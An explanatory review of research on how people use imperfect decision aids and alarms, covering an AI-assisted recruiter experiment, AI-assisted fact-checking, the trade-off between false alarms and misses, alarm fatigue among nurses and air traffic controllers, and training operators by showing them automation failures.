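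The recruiters assessed the first four applications without AI and the next eight as practice, with AI advice if they had been assigned it. After each of these 12 decisions, they learned whether they had been right. The main results cover the last 32 applications, for which they got no feedback. One group worked without AI throughout. The others had an AI that was perfect, right about 85% of the time, or right about 75% of the time, and their instructions stated its accuracy. The two imperfect AIs were realistic because they were based on algorithms that about 400 software engineers had written for the same data in an earlier study. The 85% AI was based on the best of these, and the 75% AI combined two average ones.

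The table shows averages adjusted for recruiters' characteristics. The score combines each decision with the recruiter's stated confidence in it, so a confident mistake counts as worse than a hesitant one.

| AI's accuracy | Correct decisions | Score (1 to 10) | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20.2 |
| About 75% | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30.2 |
| About 85% | 74.4% | 7.16 | 18.8 |
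| Perfect | 84.8% | 7.84 | 18.8 |

Recruiters with the 75% AI were correct one percentage point more often than those with the 85% AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). The difference in scores was borderline (p = 0.06, or 0.05 after further adjustment for experience and initial accuracy). Both groups did better on average than recruiters without AI, but the 85% AI group's advantage was not significant on either measure.

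The effect on time is much clearer, though it does not quite fit the idea that people make less effort when they have a good AI. Recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long on each application as those without any AI, while those with the 75% AI spent 50% longer. The users of the 75% AI hardly clicked on more information, so they may mostly have spent the extra time thinking about what they had already seen. If the one-point gain in correct decisions is real, each additional correct decision took about 19 minutes of extra work, or roughly $13 at the average wage.

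Recruiters followed the 85% AI in about 74% of cases and the 75% AI in about 53%. Together with the recruiters' accuracy, these rates imply that they rejected roughly 52% of the wrong advice from the 85% AI and 95% from the 75% AI. But they also rejected more of the right advice from the weaker AI, roughly 31% compared with 22%, which cancelled nearly all of the benefit.

The 95% looks too high for people who were right only 72% of the time without help. Two independent judges who are right 72% and 75% of the time would agree in about 61% of cases, more often than these recruiters agreed with their AI. Perhaps some recruiters went against the AI on principle. Its mistakes may also have been easy to spot, although according to the instructions it had erred on close calls.

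Dell'Acqua also used the difference between the two imperfect AIs to estimate that following the AI more often lowered recruiters' scores. That method works only if which AI recruiters had affected their scores through how often they followed it, and in no other way. But the two AIs also differed in the quality of their advice, and recruiters with the 75% AI spent longer thinking.

Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the weaker AI's benefit. Their accuracy with it was 3.1 percentage points higher than that of experienced recruiters without AI, while the gain among less experienced recruiters was 0.4 points. Less experienced recruiters benefited more from the perfect AI, which experienced recruiters overruled too often. These subgroups are small, so the contrast is only suggestive. Overall, recruiters with the weaker AI outperformed those without AI by 3.3 points in the first half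 of the 32 scored applications and 3.1 points in the second, although according to the paper's summary they learned to work with the AI and improved.

### Criticism of the recruiter experiment

In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) objects that the experiment compares two poor options. Recruiters with the 85% AI would have been right 85% of the time if they had always followed it, but their interventions reduced that to 74%. Those with the 75% AI did no better than the AI would have done alone. Collins concludes that for simple prediction tasks like this one, an employer should remove the recruiters instead of trying to keep them attentive.

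This objection is strong where full automation is acceptable. Dell'Acqua replies, in effect, that most firms are unwilling to leave hiring to an algorithm, partly because applicants can learn to write CVs that deceive it. But the applications in the experiment contained no such deception, so the recruiters had no chance to show that they could detect it.

Collins also noticed that the instructions described the 85% AI as performing "very well" and making "a few mistakes", and the 75% AI as performing "well" and making "some mistakes". These descriptions may have affected the recruiters more than the stated accuracy did. If so, an employer could get the same attentiveness by describing a good AI more modestly instead of making it worse. Collins proposed a replication that mixes the descriptions and accuracy figures, and predicted that the difference in recruiters' accuracy would not recur.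 He was more optimistic that the effects on time and effort would.

*Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, a more recent summary from Dell'Acqua's own institute, the HBS AI Institute, calls the results "clear and striking". It still cites the study as a 2022 working paper and mentions no replication. It stresses that Dell'Acqua is not recommending that organisations simply use worse AI, and suggests instead that AI systems could signal their uncertainty about borderline cases.

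### Fact-checkers and less informative advice

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky tested more directly whether withholding information from people improves their decisions. Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, and they could look things up. OpenAI's GPT-4o estimated the probability that each statement was true. The researchers had calibrated these probabilities so that, for example, about 70% of the statements rated at 70% were true.

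The analysis relies on a function V(x), the chance that a person judges a statement correctly after seeing the AI's probability x. Suppose the AI would give one statement 50% and another 90%, while a less informative AI might give both 70%. Blurring the advice helps only if V(0.7) is greater than the average of V(0.5) and V(0.9). If V curves upwards everywhere, like a bowl, V(0.7) can't exceed that average, and people should see the AI's full assessment. If AI advice discourages effort strongly enough, V can bulge upwards in places, and blurring would then help.

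In the first stage, 1,501 US adults made 45,030 judgements, and the estimated V was approximately bowl-shaped. People put in less effort when the AI's advice was confident, spending about 40% less time on statements the AI rated as certainly true than on those it gave a 50% chance of being true. But confident advice was usually right, and this outweighed the loss of effort.

A second stage with 2,000 other participants tested policies chosen on the basis of the first.

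| What participants saw | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| Only the overall share of true statements | 68.9% |
| One of three probabilities (low, middling or high) | 72.5% |
| The AI's own probability for each statement | 72.3% |
| The AI's own probability, for uncertain statements only, while the AI decided the rest | 74.9% |

Withholding the AI's assessments made people work roughly a tenth harder on the study's measures of effort, but they still did worse. Reducing the advice to three levels made no significant difference. The drop in effort when people saw the assessments did little damage to their own judgement. The researchers estimate that it lowered the chance that a participant's own information pointed to the right answer by only about 0.1 percentage points, though by 2.7 points for statements that the AI rated as probably false.

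People's main mistake was relying on the AI too little. When it was confident, they would have done better just to follow it. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this mostly to people's overconfidence in their own information. They estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting people's tendency to undervalue the AI would have raised it by only 0.1. A less accurate aid would make the problem worse, because it would give overconfident people another reason to ignore good advice.

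The two experiments differ in ways that may explain the contrast. The fact-checkers were amateurs, and their effort fell much less than that of the recruiters, who spent nearly 40% less time per application with the 85% AI than with the 75% one. The fact-checkers also saw a separate probability for each statement, so they could tell where their help was needed, while recruiters with the better AI knew only that it was right 85% of the time. A good AI that shows its confidence in each case might therefore provide much of the benefit that Dell'Acqua hoped to get from a worse one.

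Agarwal and colleagues also used V to predict results with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol with web access, which judged 86.4% of statements correctly on its own. They predicted that people would judge 83.0% correctly if they made every decision after seeing the model's assessments. The predicted accuracy for the best division of labour is 86.7%, so human attention would add very little on this task, however well a designer preserved it. These predictions assume that people would respond to a given probability from the new model as they did to one from GPT-4o.

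### How inaccurate is too inaccurate?

An aid is worse than none when its reliability falls below about 70% to 75%, according to work by Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon cited in Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*. People may continue to depend on an aid even when they would do better to ignore it, according to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect*. Designers therefore can't assume that users will stop relying on an aid that has become too inaccurate.

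The threshold is easy to misread for alarms because it concerns how well the aid separates normal from faulty readings, and is a poor guide to how often an alert is true when faults are rare. In this work, a reliability of 75% corresponds to bell curves for normal and faulty readings whose averages are 1.35 standard deviations apart. In the invented example near the start of this report, the averages were two standard deviations apart. That alarm was therefore well above the threshold, even though only about 0.5% of its alerts were genuine at its lowest setting.

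A single accuracy figure also can't suit every task. An aid that is right 70% of the time can help someone who is right 55% of the time more than someone who is right 90% of the time. The 75% AI in the recruiter experiment was at the upper end of the range, and its users still did slightly better than recruiters without AI, but recruiters were only 72% accurate without it.

Ignoring bad advice also takes time. Zhang and colleagues had students sort shapes into two categories, either alone or with an aid that was right 82% or 50% of the time. The 50% aid was no better than tossing a coin, and students could learn this from the feedback they received after every trial. They were still slower with it than with no aid. The 82% aid did not make them significantly faster overall.

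Professionals can also perform worse with an imperfect aid. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO)*, Rovira and Parasuraman (2007) studied controllers who used automation to help detect conflicts between aircraft. The controllers detected conflicts better and sooner with reliable automation than by hand, but their performance got significantly worse when the automation was imperfect. They nevertheless felt more confident that they could manage without it. The imperfect automation seems to have made them more willing to rely on themselves, but not good enough to compensate for its errors.

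### Does a worse aid hold people's attention?

The case for making an aid less accurate throughout assumes that seeing more errors keeps people's minds on the task. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2018) tested this in *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* with 16 employees of ONERA, the French aerospace laboratory. The participants supervised an autopilot that steered a simulated drone around obstacles, and had to order an emergency descent if it chose the wrong side. The autopilot was wrong in 5 of 67 manoeuvres (7%) on one day and 27 of 67 (40%) on another. About every two minutes, participants answered a question on a second screen about what they had just been thinking.

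The participants noticed the difference in reliability. On a five-point scale, their trust averaged 3.8 for the more reliable autopilot and 2.9 for the less reliable one, which they also found slightly more demanding to supervise. But their minds wandered to unrelated matters about equally often in both conditions. Such thoughts rose from 30% of reports in the first ten minutes to 47% in the last ten.

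With only 16 people, the study could have missed a modest effect. Gouraud and colleagues also note that their participants were novices and that complacency may take longer than one session to develop. Someone can also daydream between manoeuvres and still look up in time for each one, so mind wandering does not necessarily mean that they failed to check.

The participants caught most of the errors, which an orange circle on the screen made easier to see. The paper reports an average of 23.4 detected errors for the condition that contained only five, so it must have swapped the labels of the two conditions. With the labels corrected, participants caught 92% of the reliable autopilot's errors and 87% of the unreliable one's. They missed an average of 0.4 errors per session with the reliable autopilot and 3.6 with the unreliable one. To miss as few with the unreliable autopilot, they would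 have had to catch more than 98% of its errors.

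## Extra false alarms or extra missed alarms

A designer can also change an alarm's threshold, which trades misses against false alarms without changing the alarm's underlying accuracy. In the laboratory, people watch the raw readings closely when their alarm misses many problems. They respond more slowly and less accurately when it often sounds for nothing. Hospital monitors already produce huge numbers of useless alarms, and nurses who have recently had more of them tend to take longer to answer the next one.

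### What operators can learn from each error

Most of this research uses Joachim Meyer's distinction between compliance and reliance. Meyer worked out that a rational operator's compliance should depend on the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are genuine, and reliance on the negative predictive value, the share of silences during which nothing is wrong. False alarms lower the first value and misses lower the second. Extra false alarms should therefore make operators doubt alerts, but not make them check while the alarm is silent, which is when omission errors happen. Extra misses should make them check during silence, but each miss is a real problem that the alarm failed to signal.

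Suppose 1 in 1,000 checks involves a real problem, and the alarm has a 99% hit rate and a 1% false-alarm rate. In 100,000 checks there are 100 problems, and the alarm sounds for 99 of them. It also sounds for 999 of the 99,900 checks with no problem, so only 99 of its 1,098 alerts are genuine, or about 9%. If the false-alarm rate doubles to 2%, 99 of 2,097 alerts are genuine, or about 5%.

Even doctors struggle with this calculation. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024), a dissertation on how people use alarms, describes an experiment in which 48 physicians tried to calculate the predictive values of medical tests. They succeeded in 10% of cases when given probabilities and in 46% when given counts of patients.

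An operator who makes 100 checks a day would soon notice if false alarms doubled from one a day to two. That operator's alarm would miss a problem only about once in 1,000 working days, or once in 500 if misses doubled. False alarms are therefore the only error that a designer could add to a good alarm often enough for operators to learn from it, because misses frequent enough to notice would defeat the alarm's purpose.

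The example so far has changed one kind of error at a time, but shifting the threshold changes both. If the readings follow two bell curves of equal width with averages 4.65 standard deviations apart, which gives the same hit and false-alarm rates as above, the trade-off per 100,000 checks is as follows.

| Threshold | Problems missed | False alarms | Share of alerts that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
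| Original | 1 | 999 | 9% |
| Lowered until false alarms double | 0.5 | 1,998 | 5% |
| Raised until misses double | 2 | 467 | 17% |

The lower threshold prevents one missed problem for about every 1,900 extra false alarms. That may be worthwhile if a miss would be a disaster, whatever the extra alarms do to the operator's attention. Planting the same number of false alarms without moving the threshold prevents no misses unless the operator becomes more vigilant.

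### Testing the distinction

In the technical report *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, which preceded their 2007 journal article, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) compared the two kinds of error directly. They had 32 students keep a drifting target in place with a joystick while watching a hard-to-read gauge whose safe range changed every 30 seconds. The gauge went out of range in 40 of the 80 scored trials. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm sounded every time the gauge went out of range, but also in 32 of the 40 normal trials. The fourth group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 out-of-range trials. Participants knew which kind of error to expect.

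| Alarm | Sensitivity (standard deviations between normal and faulty) | Seconds to report a failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.03 | 0.82 |
| Perfect | 3.20 | 0.42 |
| Many false alarms | 2.04 | 1.91 |
| Many misses | 2.61 | 0.88 |

People with the alarm that missed failures behaved much as Meyer's analysis implies. They caught 95% of the failures it missed, and when it sounded, they responded as fast as people with the perfect alarm. People whose alarm gave false alarms wrongly agreed with 35% of them. When the alarm was right, they took 1.69 seconds to respond, four times as long as the perfect-alarm group, presumably because they checked the gauge first.

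But false alarms also reduced reliance, which Meyer's analysis does not predict. The false-alarm group tracked the target worse than the perfect-alarm group even while the alarm was silent, apparently because they were watching the gauge when they didn't need to. A designer who wanted vigilant operators might welcome this extra watching, but the experiment can't show whether it would be useful, because that group's alarm never missed a failure for them to catch.

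The 95% catch rate is also a weak argument for adding misses. People whose alarm missed four failures in five were no better at detecting failures than people with no alarm, and their tracking suffered. They were in effect monitoring for failures themselves. Both faulty alarms were far worse than anything a hospital or airline would install, and each group had only seven or eight people.

Dixon and colleagues suggested that false alarms did more damage partly because people notice them more. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, followed up this idea with 68 people who monitored drones using a collision-avoidance aid. They made the aid's misses and false alarms equally noticeable, and both reduced trust by a similar amount. People complied more with the aid that missed collisions and relied more on the one that gave false alarms,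 in line with Meyer's distinction. Outside the laboratory, the two errors are seldom equally noticeable, because a false alarm interrupts someone's work while a miss may be discovered hours later or never.

People seem to react strongly to misses they notice. In an experiment by Gérard and Manzey that Schuler reviews, people were about 25% less likely to follow an alert without checking it when the share of genuine alerts fell from 90% to 70%. A fall from 98% to 93% in the share of silences that were safe had the same effect on their reliance. But a silence that is wrong 7% of the time is wrong thousands of times more often than the one in the example above, which is wrong about once in 99,000 checks.

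### When doubt leads to checking

An operator who doubts an alert can look for more evidence or ignore it. When people ignore an alarm or respond late because it has so often been false, researchers call this the cry-wolf effect. False alarms help keep operators vigilant only if they lead operators to check alerts rather than ignore them.

Schuler also reviews four experiments that Manzey and colleagues ran in a simulated chemical plant. When participants could not verify an alarm that was usually false, they ignored many of its alerts. They ignored far fewer when they could check the underlying data, even if checking took some effort. But participants went back to ignoring alarms when their other task became more demanding. Operators with several tasks competing for their attention, who are the most prone to complacency, are therefore also likely to respond badly to extra false alarms.

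Ignoring alarms can be rational. Let c be the cost of checking an alert, and let S be the stake, meaning the value of dealing with a real problem plus the cost of missing it. A rule that Schuler sets out implies that checking beats ignoring only if the share of genuine alerts is greater than

c/S.

If the stake is 15 times the cost of a check, the limit is 6.7%. The operator in the example should check every alert when 9% are genuine, but ignore every alert once false alarms double and only 5% are genuine. The limit is much lower when lives are at stake, but the cost of a check is also higher if a nurse has to leave another patient to do it.

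Schuler also pooled 22 papers on people who used an imperfect alarm while doing another task. As alerts became less trustworthy, people followed them blindly less often and checked them more often. Checking became more common than blindly following when fewer than about 70% of alerts were genuine. Only three of the papers had data on how often people checked alerts, so the 70% figure is rough.

### Air traffic controllers

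Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, looked for a cry-wolf effect among working controllers, who receive conflict alerts when two aircraft are about to come too close together. The researchers examined radar tracks around 497 alerts at five facilities to see which alerts were true, and whether and how soon an aircraft then changed course. Overall, 47% of the alerts were false. Facilities with more false alerts did not have more late or missing responses to true ones, or more cases in which aircraft came too close.

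Controllers often acted before the alert sounded, which probably explains the result. Their main job is to watch the traffic, with the alert as a backup, so they can quickly recognise a false one. The study also doesn't support the idea that false alerts keep controllers vigilant, because they had good reason to watch the traffic anyway. A comparison of five facilities could miss a modest effect, and an alarm that is right about half the time is more reliable than many.

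Other controllers work with less reliable alerts. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings at en-route facilities were nuisances. They based this partly on whether and when controllers responded, so they may have counted as nuisances some genuine conflicts that a controller had already resolved. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024), experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts from 11 months in West African upper airspace and judged 313 of them false, leaving only two genuine alerts. The false alerts were 99.4% of the total, though the abstract gives 99.9%.

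### Nurses and monitors

Bedside monitors in hospitals sound an alarm when a patient's vital sign leaves its set range or the heart's rhythm seems to change. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm from 461 adults in the intensive care units of one San Francisco hospital for 31 days. Most of the 2,558,760 alarms were silent messages, but 381,560 were audible, or 187 per bed per day. At that rate, a nurse with two such patients would hear one about every four minutes.

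Specialists checked 12,671 of the heart-rhythm alarms and found that 88.8% were false. Even among 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment. The hospital had made some alarms more sensitive than the manufacturer's defaults, for example by lowering the upper heart-rate limit from 150 to 130 beats per minute.

Clinical alarm fatigue occurs when so many useless alarms sound that staff become desensitised to all of them. Drew and colleagues cite a patient whose heart stopped after several low-heart-rate alarms that nobody on the unit remembered hearing. In one survey covered by *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (2026), 93% of nurses said alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms.

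In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours to measure their responses to alarms. They counted an alarm as actionable if it led, or should have led, to treatment or a consultation. Only 12.9% of alarms about patients' conditions were actionable in intensive care, and 1.0% on a general ward. They then timed how long nurses took to check on a patient when a potentially critical alarm sounded and no clinician was in the room.

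| Non-actionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours | Intensive care: estimated response time (minutes) | General ward: estimated response time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 | 7.7 |
| 30–79 | 5.3 | 11.5 |
| 80 or more | 8.5 | 15.6 |

These estimates come from a statistical model. In the raw data for the general ward, the group with the most alarms had the quickest median response, at 8.3 minutes, and the difference appeared among the slowest responses. A tenth of the alarms in that group went unanswered for more than an hour. The study was too small to adjust for workload or how ill the patients were, and a nurse whose patient sets off many alarms may simply be busier. The nurses may also have learned, correctly, that a particular child's alarms rarely meant anything.

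A larger study by the same group suggests that nurses do not come to ignore all alarms. According to HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017), 50 of the 11,745 alarms were critical, and nurses answered those in about a minute on average. Responses to all alarms averaged more than ten minutes, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017). Nurses presumably had other clues to which alarms mattered, such as the patient's condition.

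### Misplaced cues at the airport

Some aids raise an alarm and also mark a place, which can be the wrong one. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, tested how such errors affect professional airport screeners. They recruited 112 screeners according to the method section, or 115 according to the paper's highlights, and analysed data from 99. The screeners looked for bombs, guns and knives in 534 X-ray images of bags, helped by a simulated explosives detector that drew a red frame around suspicious areas.

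The detector flagged 48 of 64 bombs for everyone and raised 32 wrong alarms. For one group, these were all ordinary false alarms on harmless bags. For another, they were all miscues, in which the detector put a red frame around an innocent object in a bag that held a gun or knife elsewhere. A third group had half of each. Both groups with miscues found about eight percentage points fewer of the knives than the group with only ordinary false alarms. The screeners may have stopped searching once they had dealt with the red frame.

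The groups found 90% to 93% of the bombs, although the detector flagged only 75%. So they must have found at least 60% of the bombs it missed. Huegli and colleagues argue that screeners can't become complacent when only 48 of 80 alarms are correct. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show that the errors kept anyone alert, because no group had a more reliable detector or worked without one.

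The miscues also show a risk of planting false alerts at random. A false alert will sometimes appear on a case with a real problem elsewhere, and the user may miss that problem while dismissing the alert. This would seldom happen if real problems were as rare as one in 1,000, but the designer would find it hard to rule out because they don't know in advance where the real problems are.

### Warnings that helped despite their errors

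Some experiments do find an advantage in alarms that err toward false alarms rather than misses. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect*, student pilots watched for air traffic conflicts while doing a tracking task. According to Schuler's account, they did better on both tasks with an alarm that gave four false alarms for every miss than with one that made the two errors equally often. This supports setting a low threshold when misses have serious consequences, and is a reason not to treat the result of Dixon and colleagues as universal. But both alarms were imperfect, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether to add errors to a good one.

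Research on drivers comes closer to supporting deliberate degradation. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver* (2026) cites a simulator study in which drivers who had received false alarms coped better with a later missed hazard than drivers who had received perfect alarms. They had learned to ignore the system, so they did not take its silence to mean that the road was clear. Designers would want this protection, but the drivers got it by giving up the benefit of the warnings. It also depends on having another reason to keep looking, which drivers have because they must watch the road anyway.

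Even one false alarm can slow people's responses. In *False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles* (2023), drivers who had received only true warnings moved out of the way faster than those who had received a false one. Whether drivers had received one false warning or two made no difference, which suggests that planting even very few errors could slow people down.

### Graded alarms

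A graded or likelihood alarm has more than one threshold and shows how likely a problem is. In the earlier example, the alarm sounded 1,098 times in 100,000 checks, and about 9% of its alerts were genuine. Suppose the designer adds a second, higher threshold to separate urgent alerts from cautions, and 95 of the 100 problems exceed it.

| Alert | Number | Genuine | Share that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
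| Urgent | 226 | 95 | 42% |
| Caution | 872 | 4 | 0.5% |

The alarm is no more accurate than before and catches the same 99 problems, but the operator now knows which fifth of the alerts to answer first. However, people may ignore the cautions, which include four real problems. Grading also doesn't help with the one problem the alarm misses, because it helps people decide how to divide their checking among alerts but doesn't make them check when the alarm is silent.

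Experiments have found smaller benefits than this arithmetic suggests. In an early test described by Schuler, Sorkin and colleagues compared a four-level alarm with an ordinary one over about 8,000 trials, but with only six students. The graded alarm helped only when the students' other task was difficult. In a later radar simulation, a graded alarm changed where people looked and how readily they reported a target, but it didn't make them better at telling targets from other objects. In Schuler's own experiments, people who were told how likely the alarm was to be right adjusted to it slightly faster.

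The kind of accuracy figure operators are given may also matter. Among the studies Schuler reviews, people made more appropriate use of an aid for identifying friendly troops when they knew what share of its alerts were correct. Bagheri and Jamieson told participants their software's hit rate and its rate of correctly staying silent, and found no improvement. When an alarm sounds, operators need to know how likely it is to be genuine, and they can't work that out from a hit rate alone.

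### Adding false alarms to a noisy ward

Frequent false alarms do not seem to have kept nurses vigilant on the general ward that Bonafide and colleagues filmed. There, 99 in every 100 alarms about patients' conditions needed no action, and when nurses were out of the room, their median response time to a potentially critical alarm was 9.8 minutes.

Adding one false alarm for every ten existing alarms would reduce the actionable share from 1.0% to 0.9%. No nurse could notice that difference, so nurses would learn nothing about the monitor but would have 10% more alarms to handle. Halving the share would require doubling the number of alarms. If the association with response time is causal, nurses would then take longer to reach patients who needed them.

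Planted alarms that imitated critical ones would be harder to ignore. But nurses still answer critical alarms within about a minute, and they might respond more slowly if they learned that these too are often false. Each planted alarm would also take a nurse away from another patient.

A ward like this would gain more from moving its thresholds the other way. In *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026), monitors in a Kenyan newborn unit produced 565,413 alarms, and 87% of them lasted 30 seconds or less. A 30-second delay would have silenced these. Some may have been early signs of real trouble, so the unit would need to check what it would miss before adding a delay. The experiment by Dixon and colleagues suggests that staff would answer the remaining alarms faster, and they could use some of the time saved to check patients whose monitors were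 quiet.

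## Showing operators failures during training

Training can show operators an aid's failures without making the aid they work with any worse, so any rise in the operators' catch rate prevents more problems overall. In the study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, training people about automation bias did not reduce omission errors. In experiments at the Berlin Institute of Technology, students who also experienced a few failures checked the aid more, and far fewer of them missed a fault the first time the aid did. But the benefit seemed limited to the kind of failure they had seen.

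### The simulated spacecraft

The Berlin experiments used AutoCAMS, a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system that normally keeps oxygen, pressure and temperature within set ranges automatically. Occasionally a part such as a valve or sensor breaks, and an aid called AFIRA sounds an alarm, names the fault and suggests what to do. The operator can accept the diagnosis or check it against tank levels, flow rates and graphs. Each reading stays hidden until the operator clicks on it, and then appears for ten seconds. Meanwhile, the operator must record a gas level every minute and click on a symbol that appears at random times.

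Participants had to click to see each reading, so the researchers knew which ones they had opened. The researchers identified the readings needed to verify each diagnosis and scored participants by the share they opened before ordering a repair. This avoids the circularity of inferring complacency from missed failures. But it treats complete verification as the standard, so by Moray and Inagaki's argument, a score below 1 doesn't prove that someone checked too little.

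Bahner, Hüper and Manzey published the best-known of these experiments in 2008. They warned all 24 engineering students that AFIRA could err. For half of the students, AFIRA also misdiagnosed 2 of the 10 faults in training. These students later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than the other half did, though still not completely. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that 21% of participants accepted AFIRA's wrong diagnosis in the test. They had generally checked its earlier diagnoses less well than the other participants. But 21% of 24 is five people, so the difference between the two groups in accepting the wrong diagnosis could have been statistically significant only if all five had been in the same group.

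### Missed faults and wrong diagnoses

In a companion study, *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) had the aid miss faults instead of giving wrong diagnoses. They again warned all 24 students to cross-check. For half of them, AFIRA also stayed silent during 2 of the 10 training faults. Participants wrote down every fault they noticed, and the experimenter told them after each 20-minute unit how they had done, so nobody could remain unaware of the failures.

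The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. AFIRA dealt correctly with the first nine, missed the 10th and 13th, and misdiagnosed the 14th. The results exclude one student who did not follow the procedure.

| Measure | Warned only | Warned and shown missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while AFIRA was silent | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Omission errors at AFIRA's first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
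| Omission errors at its second missed fault | 22% | 18% |
| Commission errors at its wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

The figures for the first missed fault correspond to 8 of 10 people and 2 of 11. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01), but its true size is very uncertain. How the training worked is also unclear. It increased checking by about a third, but people who caught the first missed fault had not checked significantly more beforehand than people who overlooked it. The training may also have made people quicker to interpret an odd reading as a fault.

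The training did not affect how thoroughly people verified AFIRA's diagnoses. Both groups opened about 60% of the readings needed to do so. In the other experiment, by contrast, wrong diagnoses made students verify later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not make them check more while AFIRA was silent, according to an earlier analysis that Bahner and colleagues summarise. The students apparently judged the alarm and the advice separately, although both came from the same aid. Muir and Moray, however, found that distrust spreads from one function of a system to another.

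A trainer who wants to prevent both omission and commission errors therefore has to show operators both missed faults and wrong recommendations. Later work by Sauer and colleagues supports this. They trained 45 people for three and a half hours with an aid that either was fully reliable, missed faults or misdiagnosed them, and tested everyone a week later on both types of failure. People who had trained with the aid that missed faults were very prone to accept a wrong diagnosis.

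If there is time to show only one type of failure, wrong advice seems the better choice. In Sauer's experiment, wrong advice caused many more errors than missed faults did. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, let people get used to a perfect decision aid, then either removed its advice or made it wrong. Wrong advice reduced the accuracy of their diagnoses much more than missing advice did. This applies to aids that recommend something. With a plain alarm, operators most need to learn to look for missed faults.

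Real automation fails in more ways than AFIRA did. *Framing Automation and Human Error* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) discusses a taxonomy by Skraaning and Jamieson that sorts automation errors by their visible symptoms, partly to help trainers write scenarios. No course could include every type of error. How much this matters depends on whether seeing one type makes people more alert to others. The Berlin experiments don't show, for example, whether someone who has seen AFIRA misdiagnose a leaking valve is more likely to doubt what it reports about a sensor.

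### The first failure

Operators tend to handle the first failure they encounter worse than later ones. This first-failure effect is a particular problem with very reliable aids, because the first failure may also be the only one. Slides from the National Academies give the example of a 0.1% failure rate, at which the typical user never encounters a failure.

Among the students who were only warned, omission errors fell from 80% at AFIRA's first missed fault to 22% at its second, so they learned about as much from one failure during the test as the others had learned from training. Training lets people experience such a failure where it does no harm.

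Suppose untrained operators miss 80% of first failures and 20% of later ones, while trained operators miss 20% of all failures. An operator who meets one failure in a career will miss 0.8 failures on average without training and 0.2 with it. An operator who meets twenty will miss 4.6 without training and 4.0 with it. Training prevents 0.6 missed failures in both cases, which is 75% of the failures the first operator would otherwise miss and 13% of those the second would.

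Manzey and colleagues tested the effect on a larger scale with 88 engineering students. AFIRA gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the very start of the session. It then gave each student either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses in a row, followed by a wrong one. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) had already reported the same experiment in *Misuse of automation*, so the two papers count as one result.

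| Correct diagnoses just before the wrong one | Commission errors without an earlier failure | Commission errors with an earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Overall, 20% of students without an earlier failure accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with 5% of those who had already experienced one. The researchers' test gives p < 0.03, though an exact test, which suits small counts better, gives p = 0.049. The early failure was part of the session, but an instructor could arrange the same experience in training. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that training cannot prevent automation bias, but experiencing a failure seems to reduce it.

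Other evidence for the effect is less consistent. If long reliable service makes people complacent, they should handle the first failure worse after 20 correct diagnoses than after 5. Molloy and Parasuraman's experiment with a single failure fitted this prediction. In the Berlin experiment, however, the number of correct diagnoses made no significant difference, and people without an earlier failure did slightly better after 20 than after 5.

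The size of the effect also varies greatly between studies. Among people who had never seen AFIRA give a wrong diagnosis, 20% accepted one in this experiment and 74% did in the study of missed faults.

People may learn from a failure only if they discover it. In AutoCAMS, the alarm stays red after a wrong repair, so operators who accept a wrong diagnosis find out that it was wrong. Participants in the 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh got no such signal, which may be why those whose software had constant reliability kept missing failures.

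### Trust recovers but checking continues

Trust and checking changed differently in the experiment with 88 students. Students who saw AFIRA fail early trusted it much less, and their trust ratings took about 20 correct diagnoses to return to their original level. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) cites a similar finding by Nesset and colleagues that trust in robots fell most sharply after the first failure.

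The students' checking did not decline as their trust recovered. Over the two-hour sessions, students who experienced an early AFIRA failure opened 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify its correct diagnoses, compared with 92.0% for the others, and did not take significantly longer. This is encouraging for trainers, who want operators to trust a good aid and still check it.

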